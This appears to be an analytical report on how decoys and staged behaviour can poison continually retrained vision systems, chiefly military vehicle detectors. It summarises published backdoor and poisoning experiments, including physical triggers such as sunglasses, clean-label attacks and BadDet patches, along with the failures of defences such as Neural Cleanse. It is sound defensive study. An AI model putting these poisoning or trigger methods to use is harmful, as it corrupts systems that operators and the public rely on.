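# Physical decoys and staged behaviour as poisoning of continually learning systems

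## How systems that keep learning collect their training data

A continually learning system is an AI system whose operators keep updating its model with new data after deployment. The model is the part that turns an input into an answer, such as a camera image into the word "truck". To train it, developers collect many examples, attach the answer they want (the label) to each one, and run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. Unlike many systems, a continually learning system then goes through further rounds of training, using whatever data its sensors and users happen to provide.

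Outsiders may be able to influence the training data without access to the operator's files. They can leave an inflatable tank in a field or drive the same odd route every night, and the recordings may later become training examples. How much harm this can do depends on the steps between the sensor and the next version of the model.

In a hypothetical example of those steps, an operator watches a border region with drones and mast-mounted cameras. A vehicle detector draws a box round each vehicle in the images and labels it "tank", "truck" or "car". Once a month the operator adds a selection of new images to the training set, retrains the detector and installs the new version everywhere.

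Ukraine runs a similar system on a much larger scale. According to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, an August 2026 release from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and new ones keep arriving. A detector trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no schedule for retraining the detector, so the monthly cycle applies only to the invented case.

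### Why operators retrain

Operators retrain systems because the world changes and no longer matches the training examples. A detector trained on summer images starts to miss objects when snow covers the fields, an army repaints its trucks, or a new type of vehicle appears. Drift is a real change over time in the data a system receives. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish it from model decay, by which they mean a loss of performance whether or not the data have changed.

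In war, the data a model encounters drifts quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small models on cheap onboard chips that developers can quickly retrain as battlefield conditions change. At sea, the US Navy wants underwater drones that recognise unfamiliar mines. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports that updating the drones' detection models used to take up to six months, and that the contractor, Domino Data Lab, says it has cut this to days. An executive of the firm gave the example of drones that had learned to recognise Russian mines in the Baltic and then had to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz. These are a vendor's figures, but the need for fast updates is easy to understand. Faster updates also leave less time to check the new data.

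Drift is hard to notice because the correct labels are usually missing when the model is in use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists what operators of driving systems can monitor until labels arrive: how far incoming images lie from a reference set, whether the model's confidence is falling, and the output of a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The labels then show how accurate the model was and in which conditions it failed.

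### One image from camera to new model

Early in March, a mast camera photographs a truck under a camouflage net at the edge of a wood and stores the image with the time and place. Ukraine uses thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors for this step, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

Most images are never used for training, because storage, labelling and training all cost money and another picture of an empty road barely improves the model. Operators therefore look for failures and unusual cases. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends giving priority to recordings made around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a proposed training method for driving models, uses failures on the road and errors in the model's reasoning to guide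 the choice of new cases. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a second model, the Critic, to search driving logs for poor driving, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The camouflaged truck is selected for a similar reason, since the detector's confidence that it was a truck was only 41%.

Selection changes the proportions of the data, sometimes a great deal. Suppose the cameras in the example record a million images in a month and the operator keeps ten thousand. A hundred images of some strange object make up 0.01% of what the cameras recorded. If the selection rule keeps all hundred, they make up 1% of the new training material. The operator wants this increase when the object is a new kind of truck, but the rule cannot detect whether somebody put the object there to be photographed.

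Next, an annotator draws a box round the truck and types the label. The operator then decides whether to use the image for training or for testing, since a model's score on images it has already learned from is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Putting neighbouring frames of one video in different sets will also inflate the score. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on road-mapping datasets in which training and test images came from the same places, and performance dropped significantly once researchers separated them by geography. A careful operator would therefore keep all of that day's images from the mast camera in the same set as the truck, which here is the training set.

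If the operator updated the detector using only March's images, it could lose much of what it had learned before, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix in older data, as *DriveFoundry* does. If the operator adds 500,000 older images to the ten thousand new ones, the hundred strange images make up only about 0.02% of the training set, but they stay in it and later months can add to them.

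Another remedy is to make large changes expensive. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study updates of this form:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w}\Big[E(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-w_{\text{old}})^{\top} H\,(w-w_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

Here $w_{\text{old}}$ stands for last month's weights, and $E(w)$ for the average error that candidate weights $w$ make on this month's labelled images. The second term penalises moving away from the old weights, and the matrix $H$ sets how steep that penalty is in each direction. The new weights are those that minimise the total. If the penalty is very steep, the weights stay where they are, and the model neither forgets nor learns anything. If the penalty is weak, the model follows the new batch closely, whatever the batch contains.

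The operator now compares the candidate detector with the one already in service. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, includes the same step in its training loop, keeping a new version only if it beats the old one in closed-loop evaluation, where the model's own actions affect what happens next. Waymo tests its retrained driving software in simulation and then puts it through a safety review. Such checks can only cover situations somebody thought to include.

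In April the operator deploys the new detector to every mast and drone. The detector's uncertainty about each image now helps determine which images are selected for April's training, so a mistake it learned in March can affect which images the operator collects afterwards.

### Where the labels come from

In the example an annotator labelled the truck, and Ukraine also uses human annotators. In *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's report on a 2025 industry summit, deputy minister Yurii Myronenko said that thousands of videos joined the dataset every day and that a dedicated team annotated them continuously. People are slow and expensive, but they can use context that a model lacks. They still judge from the recording, though, so even a conscientious annotator will label a good enough imitation of a tank as a tank.

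Models can do the labelling instead. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "advanced auto-labelers" that categorise the extracted driving data before retraining. Such a labelling model runs outside the vehicle and need not work in real time, so it can be larger than the model on the road. The deployed model can also label its own inputs and keep the labels it gives with high confidence, which avoids the need for a separate labelling model. The vehicle detector might accept every "truck" label above 95% confidence without human review. A confident mistake then becomes a training example and makes the same mistake more likely. Abbaspour and colleagues note that automatic labels contain errors, and that human review of them is slow because nobody can predict where the errors will occur.

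Labels can also come from what happens after the data is collected. *Physical AI* points out that early large-scale data collection on real robots focused on grasping, where a robot can tell whether it is holding the object and so label each attempt a success or failure. For the vehicle detector, the equivalent would be a patrol that visits the wood the next morning and finds the truck. Such outcomes are harder to dispute than someone's judgement of a picture, but most vehicles that a camera records are never visited. An operator may combine all these methods, using a model to draft the labels, people to check the doubtful ones, and later outcomes to correct a few.

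### How often the model changes

The operator in the example periodically retrains the detector on newly accumulated data to produce a new version. The interval between versions can be much shorter than a month. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes the Aegis Combat System, which US Navy ships use to detect and track threats. Specialists download mission data, analyse them on shore and use the results to update the system's weights, for example so that the radar better separates real threats from other tracks. Lockheed Martin says this once took weeks and now takes hours, with much of the testing automated. The company and the Navy also want to move the processing on board, which would bring the updates close to real time.

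Other systems update after every input. A spam filter can adjust its weights a little each time a user marks a message as junk, and then discard the message. No batch builds up for a person to inspect, and a bad example takes effect at once. Robot fleets can come fairly close to this. *Physical AI* describes a method, SOP, that streams the robots' experience and signals from human interventions to a central learner.

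In some systems, the model's weights stay fixed and a stored template changes. A phone that unlocks by face keeps a numerical description of its owner. After a confident match, it may treat the new picture as correctly labelled and blend it into that description, so that it keeps recognising the owner as a beard grows. As a result, the phone may accept a face that it would have refused a year earlier.

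Some models also adapt during use, adjusting to the inputs they are processing, usually without labels. On a foggy morning, a detector might recalculate what counts as normal brightness and contrast from the last few hundred images. Some designs discard the adjustment afterwards, but others keep it, in which case the morning's images have a lasting effect, much as training examples would.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

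Data poisoning means causing a model to learn something false or harmful by influencing its training data. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned training set as $D' = D \cup \Delta$, where $D$ is the honest data and $\Delta$ is the attacker's contribution, limited to some budget. Ruining a model's overall accuracy typically requires broader access to the data than causing errors on a few chosen inputs, for which a few well-chosen samples can be enough.

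A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a model's output only when a particular trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor might label vehicles correctly, except that it labels any tank with a certain marking on its side as "car". Ordinary test scores are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the detector behaves normally on everything else.

Evasion causes a model to make a mistake when it is used, without changing the model. If a patterned net hides a tank from a detector, the detector will find the tank as soon as the crew takes the net off.

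Gupta and Passerone also judge that evasion can require no more than a line of sight to the sensor, whereas data poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline or sustained physical proximity to the hardware. Operators therefore guard the pipeline. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies using the Ukrainian platform work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Such a perimeter protects files, but a system that retrains on field images also takes in data from places its operator does not control, where an attacker needs only a line of sight to get an image recorded. To change the model's behaviour, the image must still be selected for training, receive a label that helps the attacker and carry enough weight in the update.

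## When a decoy counts as poisoning

Physical poisoning is data poisoning done only by placing objects or behaving in certain ways where a system will record it, with no access to the stored data or the labels. The object is often a decoy, which is an object or signal, such as an inflatable tank, that its maker wants observers to mistake for something else. Staged behaviour is what people do so that an observing system will record it and learn from it. Sending empty trucks down the same road every night is staged behaviour if the purpose is to get the trips into the other side's training data.

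Published catalogues of attacks on AI come close to describing decoys as poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, has an entry for poisoning patterns that sensors pick up from the physical world, but classes it as a type of backdoor, although a decoy can do damage without the trigger that a backdoor needs. *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes decoys among the things an adversary may acquire to disrupt or degrade a model, but does not mention training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists open-source datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as the routes for introducing poisoned data. All of these supply existing files, whereas an attacker who sets up an inflatable tank acts before the data is recorded.

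An attacker working at that distance has much less control. Someone in the field is an append-only attacker, who can add new observations to the training data but cannot edit or relabel what the operator has stored. Genuine pictures of tanks stay in the dataset, and the annotator labels each new picture with whatever they believe it shows.

A photograph of an inflatable tank is a true record of what stood in the field, but a model can still learn something false from it. Here, a model has learned something false if the added material makes it more likely to err in the situations where its operator will rely on it. Motive does not matter, so an army that puts out inflatable tanks only to draw missiles may poison the other side's detector by accident.

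### Seven conditions

A decoy in front of a camera has not yet poisoned anything. For the attacker to gain from the model's training, all of the following must hold:

1. A sensor records the scene.
2. The operator, or a program working for the operator, selects the recording for training.
3. The recording receives a label that serves the attacker.
4. The operator keeps the example until the next round of training.
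5. The example has enough influence on the update to change some of the model's answers.
6. The operator's tests miss the change.
7. The attacker later faces the new model in a situation where the changed answers help.

Strictly speaking, poisoning has occurred as soon as the model's answers get worse. Whether anyone is harmed depends on whether testing catches the change and whether the attacker later has a chance to exploit it.

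Selection keeps most recordings out of the training set, but an attacker can exploit it. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, studied active learning, in which a program picks out the most informative examples for people to label. They altered images so that the program would rate them as highly uncertain and select them. The attack succeeded in up to 94% of cases with a poisoning budget of 0.5% to 1%, and human annotators could not see the alterations. The researchers edited the image files directly, with a precision that cannot be matched with canvas and paint, so a physical decoy has to rely on its unusual appearance alone to be selected.

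Early laboratory work assumed that the attacker could choose the labels. Strom (2021) points out in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps master's thesis, that a human observer would label the planted examples in practice, a step these experiments did not require. Later "clean-label" attacks avoided this problem by using images that a person labels correctly but that still mislead the model.

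In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, manipulated such a model by inserting unlabelled examples that made up 0.1% of the dataset. Unlabelled data is easier to poison because operators review it less strictly than labelled data.

These percentages show roughly how much of the training data an attacker needs to influence. In the invented border system, a hundred strange images made up about 0.02% of the training set once the operator had mixed in older data. That is a fifth of the share Carlini used, and Carlini could craft every example exactly. A single decoy that one camera photographs a few times is unlikely to change the model much, unless the training set contains very few other examples of that kind of object.

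Needing all seven conditions to hold also makes the attack less likely to succeed. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all seven would hold only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). More decoys improve the odds that some recording gets through, but they help less when the failures share a cause. For example, if one patrol discovers how to recognise the inflatables, the operator may relabel every picture of them.

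### Deceiving now and poisoning later

The same inflatable tank can fool people at the time, mislead the next model, do both or do neither. The outcome depends on what the crew decides and, separately, on how the data is labelled.

| What the drone crew does | What happens to the recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the inflatable | The wreckage turns out to be fabric, and an annotator changes "tank" to "decoy" | Deceives now |
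| Recognises the fake and flies on | A labelling model that has only the image stores it as "tank" | May poison later |
| Attacks the inflatable | The operator stores it as a confirmed "tank" | Deceives now and may poison later |
| Recognises the fake and reports it | The operator deletes the image or labels it "decoy" | Usually neither |

The crew may fly on while the image of the decoy still goes into the training set labelled as a tank. This case is easy to overlook because nobody on duty made a mistake, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

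### Evasion, saturation and digital tampering

Evasion can stop working even while the object that causes it stays in place. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple reported in June 2026 that Russian military vehicles had appeared in patterns resembling the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones. AI experts expected any such vivid pattern to work only briefly. Retraining is one likely reason, since every striped truck that somebody identifies can become a correctly labelled training example, and within a few months the paint may help the opponent's detector.

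An error that lasts several seconds can still be evasion. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), an overview of models that predict how a scene will develop, describes physical trials in which researchers placed objects near a parked vehicle. The objects distorted the system's estimate of where the vehicle had been, and so its prediction of where the vehicle would go. The planned route changed, though the trials did not include crashes. The system used a short memory of recent observations, and its weights did not change.

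Strom compared the effort that evasion and poisoning require, using a simple classifier that separates two clusters of simulated two-dimensional points. To cause a given error, an attacker had to move one training point about 165 times as far, on average over 10,000 trials, as they would have had to move the input itself. But the poisoning did wider damage, reducing the classifier's accuracy to about 77.5% of its previous level. Strom assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the algorithm, and the simulated points are much simpler than drone video. The result still suggests why someone who wants to hide a single tank for an afternoon would choose evasion.

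Saturation uses up the other side's weapons or attention, and it works even if no model learns anything from the decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia sends towards Ukraine among armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a reflector that gives it a radar signature close to that of an armed drone. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who knows that many of the drones are decoys can still lose money if nobody can tell in time which ones they are.

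An attacker who gets into a data store has far more control over the training data than one who puts an inflatable tank in a field. Securing the store can keep out the intruder, but it doesn't stop the system from recording the tank. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker reaches a robot's stored recordings through a compromised logging path, a data-aggregation service or an insider's access, and modifies a limited share of them before the next round of training. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the model's design, original weights and loss function.

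Planting text or pictures on the web is more like physical poisoning, because the attacker is again an outsider who can add material but has to hope that a collector picks it up. However, a planted file can reach the training set unchanged, while a decoy has to work despite distance, weather, camera angle and compression. In Strom's example, developers train a vehicle recogniser on open-source pictures. The attacker can either put doctored images on the web for the developers to collect or change the camouflage of real vehicles to fool the finished system. If the system learns continually, changing the camouflage can also poison it, because pictures of the repainted vehicles may be used in the next round of training.

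### Opponents who change their habits

People also change their behaviour because a model is judging them, often without wanting to damage it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant, whose true features are $x$, then presents the features $y$ that maximise $f(y)-c(x,y)$, where $c$ is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so a rejected Contestant will change only if some acceptable set of features costs less than 2 to reach. The parents are adapting to the existing rule, so their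 behaviour is similar to evasion.

Once the operator retrains on the changed behaviour, a loop begins. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that alter the thing they predict, and treat strategic classification as a special case. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely. They write repeated retraining as

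$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the version in service, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the data that people produce while it is in service, and $\ell$ measures error. The process settles down if the error function is smooth and suitably bowl-shaped, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without those assumptions it may never settle.

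None of this requires anyone to plan for the next version of the model. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) consider people who do plan for it in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* They imagine a spam filter that its owner retrains every couple of hours, and spammers who change their messages once a week. By the time the spammers count their successes, the filter has already been retrained on the new messages. Let $\mu$ be the messages, $\theta$ the current filter, $\theta_R(\mu)$ the filter after retraining on those messages, and $R$ the spammers' loss. Spammers facing a filter that rarely changes would minimise $R(\mu,\theta)$, which is evasion. Against the fast filter they should minimise $R(\mu,\theta_R(\mu))$, choosing messages for the effect that training on them will have. An operator who updates faster than outsiders adapt therefore lets the outsiders move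 first. Zrnic and colleagues show that this can suit both sides in some settings, but their outsiders want a favourable result for themselves and are not trying to break the model.

Suppose an army moves its supply runs to the night because drones keep finding its trucks by day. If it keeps to the new timetable, the change is drift, and a detector that learns to expect trucks at night has learned something true. If the army returns to daylight as soon as a detector retrained on the night-time recordings is in service, that detector has learned something false, even though the recordings could be identical to those in the first case. The second army also breaks the assumption that Perdomo and colleagues need, because its behaviour changes abruptly when a new version arrives, however small the update.

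### Hard cases

An inflatable tank labelled "tank" may do little to poison a model if the imitation is very good. If its picture is indistinguishable from one of a real tank, the model already called it a tank before the update and will still do so afterwards. The operator's count of tanks is wrong, but the model's weights hardly change. A slightly flawed imitation can do more harm, because once the model has learned that an object with visible seams and no track marks behind it is still a tank, it becomes easier to fool with the next cheap copy.

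If the annotator labels the same inflatable "decoy", the label is correct and the example will normally improve the model. It would count as poisoning only if learning from it made the model worse at recognising real tanks.

If a detector dismisses a real tank disguised as a decoy, that is evasion. If the operator then stores the picture as "decoy", the mistake can also poison the next version by teaching it to dismiss real tanks that look like that one. If somebody finds out what the object was and corrects the label, the picture becomes one of the most useful in the set. In the nearest reported case, the decoy was itself a real but damaged tank. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published in December 2026, includes a Ukrainian brigade spokesman's account of how Russian forces camouflaged the damaged tank to look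 like one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Labelling the damaged vehicle "tank" would be correct, but labelling it "active firing position" would be wrong, so the picture could poison a model that learns to recognise firing positions and be harmless to one that only learns to recognise tanks.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on streets that were nearly empty. The phones acted as a decoy for a line of slow cars. The stunt was evasion because it changed a live estimate. It would have become physical poisoning if Google had later trained a traffic forecast on the phones' movements and this had made the forecast less accurate. Ride-hailing drivers have used a similar method for money. In research cited by Zrnic and colleagues, drivers logged off together,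 waited for the shortage to push up fares, and then logged on again. Fares can rise this way under a fixed pricing rule, without any learning by the algorithm.

Kate Rose's 2019 clothing is printed with number plates so that automatic plate readers record a passing shirt as a car. A reader may transcribe every character correctly and still log a vehicle that wasn't there. These false records are a nuisance to anyone who searches the database, but they would poison a model only if it were trained on them, for example to learn how much traffic each street normally has.

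### Does an exposed decoy help the defender?

Decoys are often discovered, and can then be added to the training set with the correct label, which gives the other side a useful example at the attacker's expense. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that develops decoys, argues that an imitation may succeed while it is new, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will identify a fake signature that is already among them. He adds that neither outcome is automatic, and he presents the effect of deception on automated classifiers as proposed, not yet observed in battle. His company benefits from demand for new decoys, so his view that old ones stop working is not entirely against his own interest.

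The argument is strong where the fake differs from the real thing in some way that the sensors can pick up. A heat camera that shows a cold engine compartment gives the model something to learn. Where the differences are small, correct labels can have a bad effect. Suppose the operator has 100 training images of real tanks that all look alike, and the opponent sets out decoys that add 300 images with the same appearance. Annotators label every one of them correctly. The chance that an object with this appearance, $A$, is real is then

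$$P(\text{real}\mid A)=\frac{r\,a}{r\,a+d\,b}$$

where $r$ and $d$ are the numbers of real-tank and decoy images, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of each that have appearance $A$. With $r=100$, $d=300$ and $a=b=1$, the result is 25%. A detector that reports objects only above 50% will stop reporting these tanks altogether. As long as the decoys stay in place, 25% is an accurate estimate. If the opponent then packs them up and parks real tanks in the same fields, the detector will dismiss the tanks. The operator could lower the threshold to 10%, but would then be chasing decoys again.

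Spam filters provided early experimental evidence for this effect. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the filter SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains the mechanism. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages containing a very large set of words. After training on them as spam, the filter treats all those words as more suspicious, so legitimate mail that uses them starts to look like spam. Nelson and colleagues also showed that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular messages. The label "spam" was correct, because the attack messages really were unwanted. Newsome, Karp and Song, in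 *Paragraph*, had already found that correctly labelled samples could obstruct learning in software that learns to recognise internet worms.

People can react to decoys in a similar way without any machine learning. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses fake passwords that defenders plant among real ones to catch intruders. The defender usually wants intruders to remain just willing to use the passwords they find. In some conditions, though, the defender does better by concentrating the fakes until intruders are discouraged from using the real passwords as well. An army might likewise accept the enemy recognising most of its decoys if they discourage attacks on its real tanks.

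The spam experiments probably overstate the danger to an image detector. A spammer can put any word in an email, whereas a decoy maker has to pay to imitate a tank's heat, weight and track marks. If a second sensor cut the share of decoys that look like tanks to the detector from 100% to 5%, the share of real tanks among objects with that appearance would rise from the example's 25% to 87%, and the detector would report the tanks again. The operator can also keep a separate set of confirmed real tanks, photographed in the same kinds of places as the decoys, and check whether each new version misses more of them. A test that used only decoys would give a perfect score to a detector that rejects everything.

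## Objects and manoeuvres that teach a false association

A detector that has learned from too many decoys may fail to detect real tanks in any setting. An attacker might prefer a backdoor, which causes the mistake only when a trigger, such as a certain object, marking or movement, is in view. A model can learn a backdoor only if its training data associates the trigger with the wrong answer.

### How a model comes to rely on an incidental cue

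Training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the object. Suppose the operator of the invented border system has thousands of pictures of tanks and trucks, and a few hundred of the vehicles have a white cross on the side. If the crosses are on trucks correctly labelled "truck", the detector gains little from the cross, because the vehicle's shape already predicts the label. If the crosses are on tanks mislabelled "truck", the shape predicts the wrong label, and only the cross separates these pictures from those of correctly labelled tanks. The detector can then reduce its error most easily by learning to associate the cross with "truck", whatever vehicle it is painted on.

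Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training task as a single sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)$$

The first part is the error $\ell$ that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The second is its error on $m$ poisoned pictures $x'_j$, which contain the trigger and all have the attacker's chosen label $y_t$. The poisoning rate is $m/(n+m)$. A large model can usually keep both parts low, because a rule about crosses doesn't affect pictures without them.

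This is also why ordinary accuracy can stay high. If one test picture in a thousand shows a cross and the detector gets all of these wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The backdoor is easier to notice when the trigger is common in honest data, because the two parts of the sum then favour different answers for the same kind of picture.

### Everyday objects on faces

In 2020 most research on backdoors used pixel patterns that the attacker inserted into image files. To find out whether ordinary objects would work too, Wenger's team at the University of Chicago photographed 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 images, 535 showed no object.

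The researchers then adapted three existing face-recognition models to the volunteers. In the poisoned part of the training set, every picture of someone wearing the chosen object was labelled with the same volunteer's name. The table gives the attack success rate when the poisoned pictures made up 25% of the training data, with accuracy on clean pictures in brackets. Each figure is an average over the 10 possible target names.

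| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

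Models without a backdoor were 99% to 100% accurate, so sunglasses reduced clean accuracy by almost nothing, while some of the other objects reduced it by up to 10 percentage points. For every object except the earrings, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose quickly with the poisoning rate, and the researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. With the earrings, the attack reached only 80% success at a poisoning rate of 40%, and clean accuracy had dropped to 75%.

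The earrings failed because a face-recognition model relies mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings sit at the edge. When the researchers used image editing to move the earrings onto the face, success rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face reduced their success from 99% to 81%. A marking on a vehicle would presumably also work best on the parts that the detector already uses to tell one vehicle from another.

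Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker. They added 65 public figures to the training set, so the attacker could contribute pictures of only 10 of the 75 people, and a quarter of those pictures showed the trigger. The target was now one of the public figures. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but success fell to 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape. In another test, digital poisoning was a fair substitute for photographs, at least for sunglasses and the bandana: after the team trained models on pictures with these objects pasted in, people wearing the real ones could activate the backdoor.

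Four defences that had worked against digital triggers did badly against physical ones. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small change that pushes any input towards one label. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot-sticker backdoor, but only 10% of those with a sunglasses backdoor and none of those with a bandana or tattoo backdoor. Activation Clustering looks for training images that produce unusual activity inside the model. It found about half of the poisoned images, but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in the same internal activity, found a little over 40% of the poisoned images, and removing those images before retraining reduced attack success by less than 2%. STRIP blends each incoming picture with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It caught between 11% and 41%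 of the pictures with triggers.

The researchers' explanation is that all four rely on a trigger affecting the model differently from normal content. Sunglasses are normal content, and the model already has features that respond to them, so a poisoned picture causes much the same internal activity as a clean one.

### Triggers that are already in the data

An attacker may not need to bring an object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside others. They represented each collection as a network of objects, where the link between two objects is stronger the more pictures they share. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. The search found jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs, among others. Jeans appeared in enough pictures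 of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards to serve as a trigger for all of them.

Models trained on such sets from Open Images, with 20% of the data poisoned, gave the attacker's answer for 68% of the pictures containing the trigger. Their accuracy on clean pictures was 72%, noticeably below the 79% reached without a backdoor. The four defences failed again. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

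The team had to create the backdoors by relabelling pictures, for example by calling every guitar photographed with jeans something else. They found that pictures suitable for this are common, and that a planted association could involve an object nobody would think to question.

Someone who can only put things in front of a camera cannot change how the images are labelled. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) gives the best indication of how much that matters. As a baseline, the researchers added correctly labelled photographs of a target person wearing sunglasses, then tested whether the model mistook a different person in sunglasses for the target. The added pictures amounted to 5% or 10% of the target's photographs. For four of the five pairs of people, the attack never succeeded at either rate.

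In the fifth pair, the attack succeeded 35% of the time at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, but the model made the same mistake 26% of the time with no added pictures. The researchers suspect that the target's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses, and success fell sharply when they removed the training pictures most similar to the trigger. An attacker without access to labels may therefore do better by strengthening a mistake the model already makes than by trying to create a new one.

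Dao and colleagues got much better results by editing image files. They left the sunglasses out of the training pictures and hid traces of them in small changes to the pixels. With the strongest method and the larger of two permitted changes, this raised success to between 85% and 100% for all five pairs. With a tennis ball as the trigger for misidentifying cats, the highest success rate was 36%. The edited pictures also caused objects or people the attacker had not chosen to set off the backdoor, which could expose the attack.

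### Patches and military vehicles

The closest published experiment to the border system comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoning works on military object detectors, and whether a separate program could find the poisoned images before training. The tests used MilCivVeh, a dataset the researchers assembled from public online sources, with 1,456 images and 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

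Their attack adapted BadDet, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for everyday images. BadDet adds a small, square, patterned patch to some of the training images and relabels the objects in them as a class the attacker chooses. When the patch appears later, the detector should assign that class to the objects in the image. The original attack used a patch 49 pixels wide in the top-left corner and poisoned 30% of the images. It succeeded 48.5% of the time on MS COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007.

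The TNO team chose "military truck" as the target class, replaced the original checkerboard with a colourful patch, and made the patch slightly transparent to imitate the effects of light and partial obstruction. They retrained two versions of the YOLO detector with patches 10 to 50 pixels wide. The ranges below cover all the patch sizes. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of real objects it finds.

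| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

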